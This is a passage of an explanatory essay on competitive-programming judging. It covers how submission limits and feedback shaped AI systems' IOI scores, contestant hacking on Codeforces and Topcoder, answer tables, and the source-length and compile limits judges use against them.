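Language models can be used to measure how much extra submissions help, because they can write thousands of programs for one task. OpenAI did this with o1-ioi, a model it had trained further for the 2024 IOI (*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, 2025). The model competed under the contestants' limits of ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. It generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. OpenAI's software grouped programs that gave the same outputs on inputs written by the model, ranked the groups, and submitted 50 programs for each problem.

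The result was 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI then raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection strategy. The score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. In a Codeforces post, a member of OpenAI's reasoning team explained that this score came from the best of the 10,000 submissions.

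The rise from 156 to 362 came from more attempts. The model sampled its programs before the judge ran them, so it couldn't fit any of them to the tests. With 10,000 submissions, the judge's verdicts replaced the selection that OpenAI's software otherwise had to do. In the contest run, the software used verdicts only to choose among existing programs. When a program solved a subtask, for instance, the software discarded candidates for harder subtasks whose outputs differed from that program's on the model's own test inputs.

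Trying many prepared programs increases the risk of accepting a wrong one, but much less than adaptive feedback can. If the tests are drawn independently, the union bound requires 1,215 tests for 10,000 prepared programs, compared with about 3,770 for 50 adaptive answers. Luck therefore probably explains little of o1-ioi's gain, though we can't calculate exactly how much because the IOI's tests are hand-picked.

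Improving the model raised the score more than allowing 200 times as many submissions did. OpenAI later tested its model o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI chose those 50 programs from 1,024 by how much computation the model had spent on each. o3 often checked a program by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing the outputs, which gave it feedback without using up a submission.

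More recent systems have also relied on selection. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes one that submits at most 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask and moving on when a subtask is solved. Other systems use verdicts to write new programs. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the developers gave the model its earlier submissions and their official verdicts before each new round, and it scored 439.28 on the 2025 IOI, about one point above the gold threshold. This score is only loosely comparable with human contestants' scores, because the model was allowed up to 50 rounds for each subtask, while contestants have 50 submissions for the whole task.

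In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) kept to 50 submissions per task, submitting ten programs in each of five rounds. After each round, the model receives the best score so far on every subtask and three earlier programs to improve on. On the 2025 problems, the larger of their two models averaged 343.9 points after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth.

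That gain of 158 points reflects both the feedback and 40 extra submissions. Ficek and colleagues also graded 200 programs from the same model without giving it any feedback, and it scored 505. Fifty submissions with feedback therefore scored about as well as 200 without it, although the feedback system picked its 50 from about 1,000 generated programs.

The feedback probably did not let the model extract tests. The scores show which subtasks still need work, but not which test failed or why. If a task has five all-or-nothing subtasks, each submission reveals at most 5 bits, and the 40 submissions before the last round reveal at most 200 bits. The model would also have to write programs designed to probe the inputs, and under the procedure it is asked only for solutions.

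Ficek and colleagues ran an adapted version during the 2026 IOI, before the problems were public. It had the same time, internet and submission limits as the contestants, but used up to 760 GPUs. The IOI did not supervise the run. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best human contestant's 498.27 and the gold threshold of 361.12.

Feedback helped less on the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where the system learned only whether a program had solved the whole problem. The larger model went from solving 9.0 problems to 9.6 in two rounds, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail feedback gives the model too little information to refine its programs, which fits the counting argument. The two or three remaining problems may also have been too hard for it.

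## What do hacks add to a fixed set of tests?

Contestants who submit repeatedly can adapt their programs to a fixed set of tests. A hacker instead adapts a test to a program, by reading another contestant's finished code and writing a test to break it. Problem setters prepare their tests before they see the contestants' programs, so they mostly guard against mistakes they expect, while a hacker can target a mistake that only one person has made.

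Anyone who reads the test-specific code for the toy prime problem can see that it fails at n = 2. A reader can also find an error in an answer table. Suppose a contestant stores 10,000 answers and one is wrong. If the judge uses 50 different values of n chosen at random, it has a 0.5% chance of testing the wrong entry. A hacker can compute all the answers with a correct program, compare them with the stored constants and submit the n where they differ.

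Hackers can exploit mistakes that setters can't prepare for, such as the hash comparisons in Forišek's example. A hacker can read the hash function in the source code and look for two texts with the same hash value. This works unless the program picks its function at random each time it runs.

### Hacking during a contest

The contest website Topcoder had a separate phase for such attacks, which it called challenges. It put competitors into rooms of twenty, and in the challenge phase they could read the programs of everyone in their room. For its 2023 tournament, Topcoder (2022) set this phase at 15 minutes online and 10 minutes on site. A successful challenger gained 50 points, and the competitor whose program failed lost all the points for that problem. An unsuccessful challenger lost 25 points, so a challenge was worth trying if it had more than a one-in-three chance of success. Topcoder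 then added every successful challenge to the system tests, so a challenge in one room could also make programs in any other room fail.

Codeforces lets contestants hack while they are still solving problems. Under MikeMirzayanov's rules, the system randomly assigns contestants to rooms of about 40. Contestants who have passed the pretests for a problem can "lock" it, which lets them read the other programs for that problem in their room. After locking, they can't submit to that problem again, even if they find a bug in their own program.

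In a guide to hacking, qwexd explains that Codeforces displays the code as an image so that hackers cannot copy it and run thousands of tests on their own computers. Hackers may retype the code by hand, but the rules forbid them to extract it with text-recognition software or browser plugins. The rules also forbid contestants to make their code deliberately hard to read. The image makes answer tables much harder to check than special cases, because a hacker can spot a suspicious condition in a few seconds but would have to retype thousands of constants to compare a long table with the right answers.

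The hacker then types in a test or submits a generator, a program that prints one. Large tests need a generator because a typed test can't exceed 256 KB, a limit mentioned in a discussion started by georgerapeanu. If the input validator finds that the test breaks the limits in the problem statement, the judge ignores the hack. Otherwise the judge runs the target program on the test and checks the output using the setters' solution.

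A successful hack earns 100 points and an unsuccessful one loses 50, so a hacker again breaks even by succeeding one time in three. But on Codeforces, hacking also takes time that could go into solving problems. The reward is large for a contestant who has run out of problems they can solve, since 100 points is as much as a 500-point problem loses in 50 minutes.

The hacked contestant loses their points for the problem. Unless they have locked the problem, they can correct their program and resubmit it, and the judge adds the hacker's test to their pretests without showing it to them. A hack can therefore help the contestant by revealing during the round that their program is wrong, while someone with the same bug in another room may find out only after the system tests.

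### Hacking after a contest

In the 12-hour open hacking phase after Educational, Div. 3 and Div. 4 rounds, hackers do not need to have solved the problem. They can copy the code as text, which makes checking a long answer table practical. qwexd suggests sorting accepted programs by running time, writing a worst-case input and trying it on the slow ones. Hackers get no points, but their tests can change the standings.

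In 2019 MikeMirzayanov announced "uphacking", which allows Div. 1 participants to hack programs for a week after almost any contest. In 2024, users answering a question from lOthBroK286 said that uphacking requires the rank of Candidate Master or higher. Codeforces automatically adds a successful uphack to the tests for future submissions. The broken program's verdict changes to "hacked" if it was a practice submission, but stays the same if the author submitted it during the contest.

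Uphacking therefore improves the tests without changing old results, but a program accepted during the contest can fail if it is resubmitted later. One user reported getting "wrong answer" after resubmitting an accepted program in a virtual contest, which replays an old round under contest conditions. *I hacked the winner of 2166 D2* (shsh, November 2025) describes breaking the winner's program with a test in which all three size parameters were 1. The winner would keep first place under the uphacking rules.

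### From source code to a new test

A user called djm03178 has described one hack in detail. The problem, Slimes, puts up to 10,000 cases in one test file. Each case has a size n, and the sizes in a file add up to at most 300,000. The setters had included files with many small cases and files with very large ones, and the hacked program had passed them all.

djm03178 looks for targets among the slowest accepted programs. This one took 1,794 milliseconds on a file with 10,000 cases and 639 milliseconds on a file with large cases. The source code explained the first figure. For every case, however small, the program called a function that did an amount of work proportional to the largest possible n. With 10,000 cases, that came to about 10,000 × 300,000 = 3 billion simple operations, which just fitted into the time limit.

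No test had combined the two sources of delay. djm03178 submitted a generator that printed 9,999 cases with n = 1 and one with n = 290,001, so the values of n added up to 300,000. The file was valid, and it made the program do the wasted work 10,000 times and also solve a large case. The two earlier running times add up to about 2.4 seconds, and the program ran out of time. Under the rules for hacks after a contest, a test like this becomes part of the permanent set, and the judge runs later submissions on it.

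Setters can learn from such a hack because the same weakness can occur in almost any problem with similar limits. djm03178 recommends that setters include such tests from the start. One commenter objected that these tests penalize low-level details, such as slow input and output, rather than the choice of algorithm.

Hacks can also break the solution the setters intended. In December 2024, djm03178 explained why many programs for a problem called Easy Demon Problem were now failing on test 25 or later, tests that came from hacks. For each query x, the usual solution goes through every way to write x as a product of two whole numbers, and looks up one factor in a set A and the other in a set B. It does this for four combinations of order and sign. If the first factor is not in A, the program skips the lookup in B, so most queries need only four lookups for each pair of factors.

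djm03178 made the program do all eight. The test used x = 196,560, which has 160 positive divisors, and the generator put all of these divisors into A and kept them out of B. Every first lookup succeeded and every second one failed. Many programs that had needed a little over 2 seconds on the original tests now took well over 4. According to the setters' published explanation, this approach was supposed to pass without further optimisation. The hack showed that they had never measured its worst case.

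### How many hacks there are, and what they hit

*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects the hacks that Codeforces had recorded by November 2024. Of 1,002,339 attempts in 1,647 contests, 393,382 succeeded. That is about 239 successful hacks per contest and a success rate of 39%, although the paper gives 42%. About 15% of attempts failed the input validator. Of the hacks that the judge ran on a program, about half succeeded, which is more than the one in three that a hacker needs to break even.

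Hack counts vary widely around the average. In Codeforces Round 262, contestants made 725 successful hacks, 622 of them on a single problem. In *I somehow hacked 36 times*, thespace (March 2025) reported breaking 36 programs for one problem. Most of them counted inaccurately or used number types that were too small. In a round that awards points for hacks, those 36 would have earned 3,600 points, more than most rounds offer for their hardest problem.

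Contestants often complain that hackers mainly attack standard hash tables. A hash table sorts its entries into buckets by a number computed from each entry, and lookups are fast when the entries are spread evenly. The standard tables in C++ and some other languages compute this number by a fixed, public rule, so a hacker can choose entries that all land in the same bucket, which the program then has to search one by one. To attack programs that used such tables for Easy Demon Problem, djm03178 filled the input with multiples of 541 and estimated that this could cause about 2.6 billion steps. Programmers can protect against such attacks by mixing a random number, for example one taken from the clock, into the calculation.

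One contestant estimated, without counting, that 90% of hacks in Educational and Div. 3 rounds are hash-related. Across Codeforces as a whole, Hort and Moonen found that about three quarters of successful hacks made a program print a wrong answer, and only about a fifth made it too slow. Attacks on hash tables normally cause a timeout, so they can't account for most hacks over the site's history. They may still make up most hacks in recent rounds, where stronger tests leave fewer ordinary mistakes to find. This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks on programs that compare hash values instead of texts, because those attacks cause wrong answers.

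Research on formal specifications provides some evidence that hacks catch errors official tests miss. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to translate 581 Codeforces problems into precise logical conditions for valid inputs and correct outputs. They checked these specifications on the official tests and on inputs from hacks, and the hacks exposed errors that the official tests had missed. The study tested specifications rather than contestants' programs, but both can leave out an awkward case. Other researchers have begun to use language models to write hacks.

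### Who faces the new tests

A hack aimed at one program can decide the results of hundreds of others, but only if Codeforces adds it to the system tests. In January 2025, djm03178 found that Codeforces had left out many of the hacks on one problem. About 30 people had hacked solutions to that problem, yet the set grew only from 10 pretests to 23 system tests. djm03178 had made four different successful hacks, and only one was included. That test caught about 300 programs that had passed the test that most others failed.

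The same month, ShirayukiNoa (2025), in *Codeforces Round 996's System Test has something wrong*, pointed to an accepted program that would have failed on their own successful hack. djm03178 found no rule requiring all hacks to become system tests. Codeforces probably leaves some out because every extra test file slows down the judging of thousands of programs. In an earlier round, it had avoided this slowdown by packing many small hacks into one file.

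Sometimes hacks are left out of the system tests by mistake. In August 2025 djm03178 noticed that six hacks made during a round were missing, and asked for the ratings to be rolled back. Error_Yuan, who had coordinated the round for Codeforces, had clicked the button that adds the hacks but forgotten to rebuild the test package before starting the system tests. Error_Yuan apologised, and Codeforces fixed the error and announced that the ratings would be updated later.

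Uphacks don't always reach the permanent set either. A user commenting on MikeMirzayanov's announcement compared two rounds from 2023. In one, the uphacks had been added to the tests but the hacks from the open phase had not, and in the other, neither had. Nobody in the thread could explain the difference.

The IOI, by contrast, does not add tests just to catch a bad program. According to Łącki, its committee corrects tests that contradict the task statement and then rejudges everyone. It may also step in if a bug in a generator produced much simpler inputs than planned, or if the grader does not check the output properly.

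One argument for this restraint is that a committee writing new tests in the middle of a contest would target the programs it happened to look at, while equally bad ones would escape. In a round some years ago, Radewoosh and one other person solved a problem with a randomized method, while the setters' solution was deterministic. Radewoosh recalls that the setters then added about 700 system tests against the randomized method, which felt like "a personal attack".

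Such a program is much more likely to fail when there are many tests. If it solves each test with probability 0.999, it passes 30 tests about 97% of the time, but 700 tests only about half the time. Radewoosh's program passed and, as far as Radewoosh remembers, won the round.

Codeforces contestants at least know in advance that others may look for tests that break their programs. Uphacking is also close to the IOI's position, since it doesn't change contest results and fixes the tests only for people who attempt the problem later.

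### Planted mistakes and invalid tests

Hackers sometimes find special cases that a programmer put in the code on purpose. *What if "landmine codes" occur in hackable Codeforces contests?* (Zaoly, 2023) gives an example from a Div. 4 round. The program had to count how many letters of a ten-letter word differed from "codeforces", and it did so correctly except for the word "xxxxxxxxxx", for which it printed −1. The hacker's test contained only that word. Ordinary tests would almost never include it, because there are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible words of ten lower-case letters.

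Zaoly suspected that the hacker had submitted the faulty program from a second account to earn 100 points, but hacks earn no points in a Div. 4 round. SakibSibly found similar programs that failed only when a file contained a particular number of cases, such as 31 or 10,067. Someone suggested in reply that people do this to appear on the list of successful hackers. In rounds that do award points, the trick is difficult because rooms are assigned at random. Error_Yuan mentions a round with 35,000 registrations. With rooms of 40, two accounts would have about a one in 900 chance of sharing a room.

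Deliberate mistakes in programs can still fill the permanent set with useless tests. In the word problem, for example, a test with "xxxxxxxxxx" is useless because no program written in good faith would treat it differently from any other word. MikeMirzayanov therefore banned users from uphacking programs with deliberate mistakes, and said he had not opened uphacking to everyone because of the risk of misuse.

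An honest hack can also do damage if a faulty input validator lets an invalid test through. During the open hacking phase of Round 891 (Div. 3), the user I_am_Polish_Girl asked why the hacks had disappeared and the system tests were running. Other users worked out that some tests for one problem contained a query with x = 0, which the problem statement did not allow. By their account, Codeforces removed these tests, cancelled the hacks that relied on x = 0 and rejudged all the submissions. One user looked at about 40 of the affected programs and found that only about six had failed solely because of the illegal query, while the others also gave wrong answers to valid queries.

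The setters' own solutions can be wrong too. Error_Yuan reported a problem where three solutions marked as correct in the setters' files were all wrong. According to users in the uphacking thread, if a hack makes the setters' solutions disagree, the system reports a failure and a person then has to find out which solution is right.

### Should hacking during rounds end?

In 2024 Um_nik, the round author whose coordinator wanted identical pretests and system tests, argued in *Hacking (as a CF feature) does not fit modern competitive programming* that Codeforces should abolish hacking during rounds. Hacking made sense when pretests were deliberately weak, but setters now try to put every test into the pretests. Um_nik thinks 99% of hacks during rounds now happen when the setters have overlooked a popular wrong solution. Each room then contains about 15 programs with the same bug, and whoever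 notices it first collects about 1,500 points, as much as for solving a fairly difficult problem. Um_nik admits to having done no research on this.

djm03178, who enjoys hacking, made a similar proposal that year. Whether a room contains a program worth hacking is a matter of luck, and so is whether anyone warns a contestant about a bug in time to fix it. Text-recognition software has become so good that the ban on it disadvantages only those who obey. Some people also lock a problem, read the programs in their room and pass them on to others. They share someone else's code instead of their own, so Codeforces sometimes accuses the original author of the leak. djm03178 would replace room hacks with one to three hours of open hacking after every rated round.

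One commenter disputed Um_nik's description, writing that most of their recent hacks had hit confused, improvised programs or ones that were obviously too slow. An easier problem may have only four to six pretests, perhaps just one of them of maximum size, and a slow program can pass if it happens to run fast enough on that one. The apology after Round 1058 in October 2025 supports this. In an update to Proof_by_QED's announcement, one of the organisers admitted underestimating how much time and memory the worst solutions to one problem would use. Using the system tests as pretests does not help if those tests are weak.

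Another contestant missed the old system because its pretests were too weak to rely on, so contestants had to convince themselves that a program was correct before they submitted it. Now they can treat passing the pretests as proof that it is correct.

Open hacking also has opponents. Hackers can choose their targets, and a contestant at the top of the standings will probably attract more of them than someone in the middle. In a rated round, contestants could move up by breaking the programs of people ahead of them, who could no longer correct their code. Contestants would have to spend hours hacking to get their best possible result. Some commenters feared that people with unusual solutions would stop discussing them after the contest to avoid attention. A supporter replied that everyone's program is eventually run on the new tests. Those tests can catch a bug that many programs share, whoever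 is targeted, but a bug in only one program is found only if someone reads that program and notices it.

In May 2026 a contestant complained that many people around them in the recent Round 1100 had passed the system tests for problem F with programs that used a few shortcuts but were too slow in theory. The contestant gave no count, but plausibly blamed the hacking rules, which require a hacker to have solved the problem and to share a room with someone else who has. If 100 of 20,000 contestants solve a hard problem, each of them has about an 18% chance of finding another solver in a room of 40. The contestant proposed 12 hours of open hacking after every round instead.

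An early reply to Um_nik had promised that changes would come soon, but contestants were still asking for them in May 2026. The current rules can be hard to find. In March, pilliamw (2026) complained in *Codeforces needs a Better Rules Page* that they were spread over five blog posts. One example was the question of why some hacks earn points and others don't. Radewoosh would settle for a clear announcement that the system tests consist of the pretests plus any unexpected hacks.

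## How much of an answer table fits under a source-length limit?

Hacks and extra tests catch only incorrect programs, so they can't break an answer table that is complete and correct. The table's weakness is its size, because judges limit the length of the source file.

### How contestants make tables

A contestant who has a correct but slow program can run it on their own computer, save the results and paste them into a second program as constants. The judge times only the second program, so the first can run for half an hour while the contestant works on another problem.

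hari64 (2021), in *No.502 階乗を計算するだけ*, left both programs in one file. The title means "Just compute the factorial", and the task comes from yukicoder, a Japanese judging site. One function multiplies the whole numbers from 1 upwards and writes every millionth result to a text file. The results stand above it in the source as a list of constants, and hari64 has switched off the line that calls the function. A comment explains that one can nearly always rearrange a formula so that huge factorials disappear, and that the table is for cases where this seems impossible.

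Codeforces seems to allow such tables. MikeMirzayanov's default rules let contestants use books, personal notes and code they wrote before the round. The rules restrict the use of other people's code and forbid special techniques for making a program hard to read, but they don't mention answer tables. A table packed into a long, unreadable string might break the readability rule. In the comments, a contestant asked about a similar case, a random string of more than 1,000 characters that nobody would retype during a contest. Another user thought it was fine because anyone could still understand how the program worked. About two years later, someone asked whether Codeforces had clarified the point and got no reply.

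Chinese contestants call the technique 打表 (dǎ biǎo), roughly "making a table". The word can also mean a table that the program fills in memory when it starts. One example is HDU 5139, a problem on Hangzhou Dianzi University's judge, which asks for the remainder when 1! × 2! × … × n! is divided by 1,000,000,007. The value of n can be as large as 10 million, and a test contains about 100,000 values of n. According to *HDU 5139 Formula 离线处理*, the official solution included a warning that direct 打表 would exceed the memory limit. The limit was 32,768 KB, and 10 million four-byte numbers need about 39,000 KB. The official method was to read all the values of n first, sort them and answer them in a single pass.

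Another option is a checkpoint table, which stores every k-th value and leaves the program to compute the rest. *hdu 5139 Formula(BestCoder Round #21)* uses one that stores every hundredth product and every hundredth factorial, and its program computes any value in between in at most 99 further steps. The table holds 200,000 numbers instead of 10 million.

Luogu's *P5285 [Twelve Provinces Joint Exam 2019] Cheating to Pass the Samples* (2019), a problem from a Chinese exam, doesn't describe what the program should compute. Contestants received all the test data and had to work out from it what each function did. Each input began with the name of a function, such as "2p" or "1wa_998244353". In the problem statement, which is written as a dialogue, a baffled contestant asks whether they can hardcode a table and is told that small tables are fine, but that the source limit of 102,400 bytes is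 too small for everything. There were no secret tests, so only the length limit prevented contestants from copying all the answers into a program.

### A factorial in 647 bytes

The yukicoder task asks for n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) modulo 1,000,000,007. Suppose n can be up to a billion. The factorial of a billion has about 8.6 billion digits, but a program can keep the numbers small by taking the remainder after every multiplication. It still needs up to a billion multiplications, and yukicoder allows one second per test.

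A complete answer table would be far too large here. A billion remainders of up to 30 bits each would take 3.75 GB, even without separators.

A checkpoint table is tiny by comparison. If the contestant stores the answer for every ten-millionth n, the program starts from the last stored value at or below n and multiplies by the numbers that are still missing. In Python, the main part could look like this:

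```
k = 10_000_000
block = n // k
result = table[block]
for i in range(block * k + 1, n + 1):
    result = result * i % 1_000_000_007
print(result)
```

For n = 25,000,003, the program takes the stored remainder of 20,000,000!, which is 491,101,308, and multiplies it by every number from 20,000,001 to 25,000,003. That takes 5,000,003 multiplications instead of 25 million, and every n needs fewer than 10 million. A constant is usually nine digits plus a comma and a space, so 100 of them take about 1.1 kB.

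ei1333333 (2019) solved the task this way in C++, and hiromi_ayase (2017) had used the same table in Java. eve__fuyuki (2024) stored only every hundred-millionth value, while hari64 stored every millionth. The judge accepted all four programs.

| Program | Checkpoint every | Constants | Source length | Slowest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eve__fuyuki, C++ | 100 million | 11 | 647 bytes | 499 ms |
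| ei1333333, C++ | 10 million | 101 | 1,464 bytes | 52 ms |
| hiromi_ayase, Java | 10 million | 101 | 5,285 bytes | 221 ms |
| hari64, C++ | 1 million | 1,001 | 19,385 bytes | 6 ms |

Among the C++ programs, having ten times as many constants makes the slowest test run almost ten times as fast. The source lengths are harder to compare. hari64's constants take up about 11 kB, and most of the remaining source is general-purpose library code. hiromi_ayase put each constant on its own line and included a long routine for reading input.

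The C++ times work out to about 5 nanoseconds per multiplication, so a program without a table would need 5 seconds for n near a billion. To finish in one second, it would need a checkpoint every 200 million numbers, which means five constants, or about 55 bytes. eve__fuyuki's program has eleven constants, about twice as many as needed. To exclude this solution, a judge would have to set the source limit below 647 bytes, which would also exclude many programs without tables.

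Under the Codeforces limit of 64 KB there is room for about 5,950 checkpoints, or some thirty fewer once the program itself is in the file. They lie about 168,000 numbers apart, so the program never needs more than about 168,000 multiplications, which take less than a millisecond. In general, a table of L bytes leaves at most

11 × 10⁹ / L

multiplications for each question. If the judge halves the limit, the program has to do twice the work. The limit never forbids the table outright, and what matters is whether the remaining work fits into the time limit.

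Wilson's theorem cuts the range the table has to cover by about half. According to the theorem, if p is prime, then (p − 1)! leaves the remainder −1 modulo p, which is the same as p − 1. It follows that n! × (p − 1 − n)! leaves 1 if n is odd and −1 if n is even. A program can therefore get the factorial of a large n from that of a small one with a single modular division, and the table only has to cover numbers up to about half a billion. The same 5,950 constants then lie 84,000 apart. If the program also works backwards from the next checkpoint when that is nearer, it needs at most about 42,000 multiplications, plus the divisions.

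Wilson's theorem also gives a quick check on a table. The last constant in ei1333333's program, for n = 1,000,000,000, is 698,611,116. With p = 1,000,000,007, p − 1 − n is 6, and 6! is 720. The product 698,611,116 × 720 is 503,000,003,520, which is one less than 503p, so it is congruent to −1 modulo p, as the theorem requires.

Such checks are worthwhile because a program with a table can still be wrong. In February 2025 the account vjudge1 (2025) submitted a 10,322-byte program with a constant for every million numbers, and it failed 10 of the 52 tests. Its first constants are right. Each is the product of a separate block of a million numbers rather than a factorial, so the program has to multiply up to a thousand of them together. The mistake may be in a later constant or in the code that uses the constants.

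### How many answers fit

Checkpoints work for factorials because each answer follows from the one before by a single multiplication. In many problems, the answer for n doesn't help with the answer for n + 1, so a contestant needs to store every answer.

Decimal digits waste space. Ordinary English source code can use 95 printable characters, counting the space, so each character can carry log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits. A file of 65,536 characters can hold

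65,536 × 6.57 ≈ 430,000 bits

which is enough for 430,000 yes-or-no answers or about 14,350 thirty-bit answers. With nine digits and a separator for each answer, the same file holds only about 5,950. The real capacity is slightly smaller, because the program has to include a short routine that unpacks the text, and some characters, such as quotation marks, need special treatment inside a string.

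These figures are for answers with no pattern; a pattern lets the contestant store less. In the toy problem about counting primes, the answer grows by one at each prime and otherwise stays the same. The table therefore needs only one bit for each n, recording whether n is prime, and the program adds up the bits. That covers every n up to 430,000. Since 2 is the only even prime, the contestant can leave out the even numbers and reach about 860,000. This problem doesn't need a table, because a good program finds all these primes in a few milliseconds, but the same packing works when each yes-or-no answer takes a second to compute. Computing 430,000 such answers would take one computer five days, so in a two-hour or five-hour contest the contestant would run out of time long before reaching the source-length limit.

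### The limits, and what they are for

The largest source limit in the next table is about 25 times the smallest, which belongs to JudgeDB, a judge that the Technical University of Munich uses for its courses. Limits also vary among ICPC contests. ICPC's *Technical Notes* (2025) for the North America Championship allow 256K bytes, the same as in Yokohama, while the Latin American regional of the 2022 season allowed 100 KB, according to ICPC's *Testing Environment and Submission System* (2023). The capacities below count a kilobyte as 1,024 bytes and assume that the answer table fills the whole file.

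| Judge | Source limit | Thirty-bit answers, packed | Multiplications left in the factorial task | Limits on compiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeDB | 10 KiB | 2,240 | 1,070,000 | 30 s; executable up to 5 MiB |
| IOI 2026 | 50 KiB | 11,200 | 215,000 | 10 s; 512 MiB of memory |
| Codeforces, default rules | 64 KB | 14,350 | 168,000 | Executable up to 32 MiB |
| ICPC Latin America, 2022 season | 100 KB | 22,400 | 107,000 | None given |
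| Kattis format, typical setting | 128 KiB | 28,700 | 84,000 | 60 s; 2,048 MiB of memory |
| ICPC Yokohama 2025 | 256 KB | 57,400 | 42,000 | 30 s; 2 GB of memory |
| ICPC North America Championship 2025 | 256 KB | 57,400 | 42,000 | None given |

Organisers rarely explain their source-length limits. In the *Judging Notes*, the Yokohama organisers give reasons for their sandbox but none for the 256 KB limit. MikeMirzayanov lists the 64 KB limit among the rules on compilation without explaining it. JudgeDB's regulations explain that a limit on real time prevents runaway programs, but give no reason for the 10 KiB limit.

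Source-length limits probably exist mainly to protect the server. A judge has to store and compile every file, and a very long file can take a long time to compile. If organisers had chosen the limits to keep out answer tables, the limits would probably vary by problem, but most contests use one limit for every problem. The setters of the 2019 Chinese exam, however, linked its 102,400-byte limit directly to hardcoding.

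The Kattis format also lets problem setters set a code limit for a single problem, though Kattis asks them to do so only when the problem needs one. The judge checks the length before it adds any files supplied by the setters, so a setter could give everyone a large table without using up the contestants' allowance. Kattis clarified the timing of this check in its 2025 changes. The Yokohama contest and the North America Championship both count the total length of a contestant's files, so contestants can't get round the limit by splitting a table across several files.

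### Tables that the compiler builds

A short source file can produce a very large executable. BuzzyBeez discovered this by accident on Codeforces while solving *Not a Nim Problem*. The program declared an array of 10 million numbers and set one of them to 1 in the declaration, so the compiler wrote all 10 million values into the executable, although nearly all were zero. Codeforces rejected the 42,653,443-byte file because the site's limit is 33,554,432 bytes. Another user suggested setting the value after the program had started, which shrank the executable to 152 KB.

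Contestants could also do this on purpose. In C++, marking a calculation as `constexpr` lets the compiler carry it out in advance and store the result in the executable. vulner_able (2025) asked in *binary file size limit for contests in cf /(c++)* whether contestants could generate huge arrays this way, and how large the file could be. An executable of 33,554,432 bytes has room for at most 8.4 million four-byte numbers, about 1,400 times as many as would fit in a 64 KB source file as decimal constants.

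A source-length limit doesn't restrict a table that the compiler computes, because the constants never appear in the source. The compiler doesn't see the test inputs, so the result is still an ordinary answer table, but it is calculated before the judge starts timing the program. Without a limit on compile time, a contestant could use a method that is far too slow for the contest and have the judge's compiler run it for an hour.

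This is a reason to limit compile time as well, whether or not the organisers had it in mind. Computing the factorial table takes a billion multiplications. A compiled program does them in about 5 seconds, but compilers usually carry out `constexpr` calculations much more slowly, so the IOI's 10-second compile limit would almost certainly be too short. If a compiler were fifty times slower than the program it produces, 10 seconds of compiling would replace only a fifth of a second of running time, which is less than a contestant would save by pasting in a few constants.

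Memory limits also restrict the size of a table. The IOI allows the compiler 512 MiB, and it counts the size of the executable towards the running program's memory limit, so a table in the executable leaves less memory for everything else. In Yokohama, contestants who use Python can't prepare a table during compilation, because the judge's compile step only checks syntax and the judge doesn't use the compiled files in the run.

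### Checking the source code directly

A setter who wants to ban tables could have a program look for them. In version 2025-09 of its package format, Kattis added static validators, programs that examine a submission's source code instead of its output. The judge gives the validator the submitted files, the programming language and the program's entry point. The validator can accept or reject the submission or, in problems with partial credit, award points.

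Setters can turn on static validation for individual groups of tests. In a course, for example, one group could give points to any program that works, and another only to programs with no array longer than 20 entries. It isn't available for problems where contestants submit only answers, since there is no source code to check.

Contestants could get around a simple rule against long lists of numbers by packing the numbers into a string or spreading them over many short lists. A rule against long strings would stop the first trick but not the second. The validator could count every constant in the file, but some legitimate programs also need many constants, such as a list of small primes or the moves of a chess knight.

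Small tables are the hardest to detect. eve__fuyuki's program stores only eleven factorials, and five would almost be enough. A simple count can't distinguish these from the constants in an ordinary program. A static validator can reject tables with thousands of entries, but a person would have to read the code to recognise short ones, just as the IOI committee has to read code to judge whether it was fitted to the tests.

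### Problems that leave no room for a table

Setters can rule out a complete answer table by choosing a problem with too many possible inputs. With room for 14,350 thirty-bit answers, a complete table can cover one input number up to 14,350, two numbers up to 119 each, three up to 24, or four up to 10. Most contest problems allow far larger inputs, such as a list of 100,000 numbers or a map of roads.

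Large answers have a similar effect. An answer of 1,000 digits can carry about 3,322 bits, so 64 KB has room for only 129 of them. This limit applies only if the digits have no simple pattern, because a program can print a million zeros without storing them. Problem setters usually ask for the remainder modulo 1,000,000,007, which saves contestants from writing code for very large numbers but also cuts every answer to 30 bits.

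Neither method helps much against checkpoints, which don't need to store every answer. The setter can make the modulus part of the input instead. In BJTU's *Problem F. Fansblog*, the input is a prime P between 10⁹ and 10¹⁴, and the program has to print Q! modulo P, where Q is the largest prime below P. A table of factorials modulo 1,000,000,007 is useful for only one of the about 3.2 trillion possible values of P.

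The task has a short solution that needs no table and again uses Wilson's theorem. The product of all numbers up to P − 1 leaves the remainder −1 modulo P, so the program can divide −1 by the numbers from Q + 1 to P − 1 to get Q! modulo P. Neighbouring primes near 10¹⁴ are about 32 apart on average, so this usually takes only a few dozen multiplications. The example in the problem statement, P = 1,000,000,007, has 69 numbers to multiply. Contestants who don't know the theorem can't get far with a table.

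Another defence is to ask many questions in one test, such as 100,000 random values of n in the factorial task. A program with 5,950 checkpoints could sort the values and handle those between the same two checkpoints together. But each gap would contain about 17 values, and the program would have to multiply through about 94% of the gap to reach the last one. That would take about 940 million multiplications in total, or 4.7 seconds, which is hardly faster than having no table.

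A setter can do this only if the intended solution can handle that many questions. In HDU 5139 it could, because n went up to only 10 million and a single pass through all the numbers was fast enough. The memory limit ruled out the complete table, but the checkpoint solution was also fast enough. It built a table at the start with one value for every hundred numbers, so 100,000 questions took fewer than 10 million further steps.

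### What a short program proves

Suppose a programmer can see all the tests, as in the 2019 Chinese exam, but must keep the program short. If the program passes, its short length is some evidence that it also works on other inputs. *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) showed how to calculate the strength of this evidence. The number of short programs is limited, so if there are enough tests, it is unlikely that any bad one passes them all by luck.

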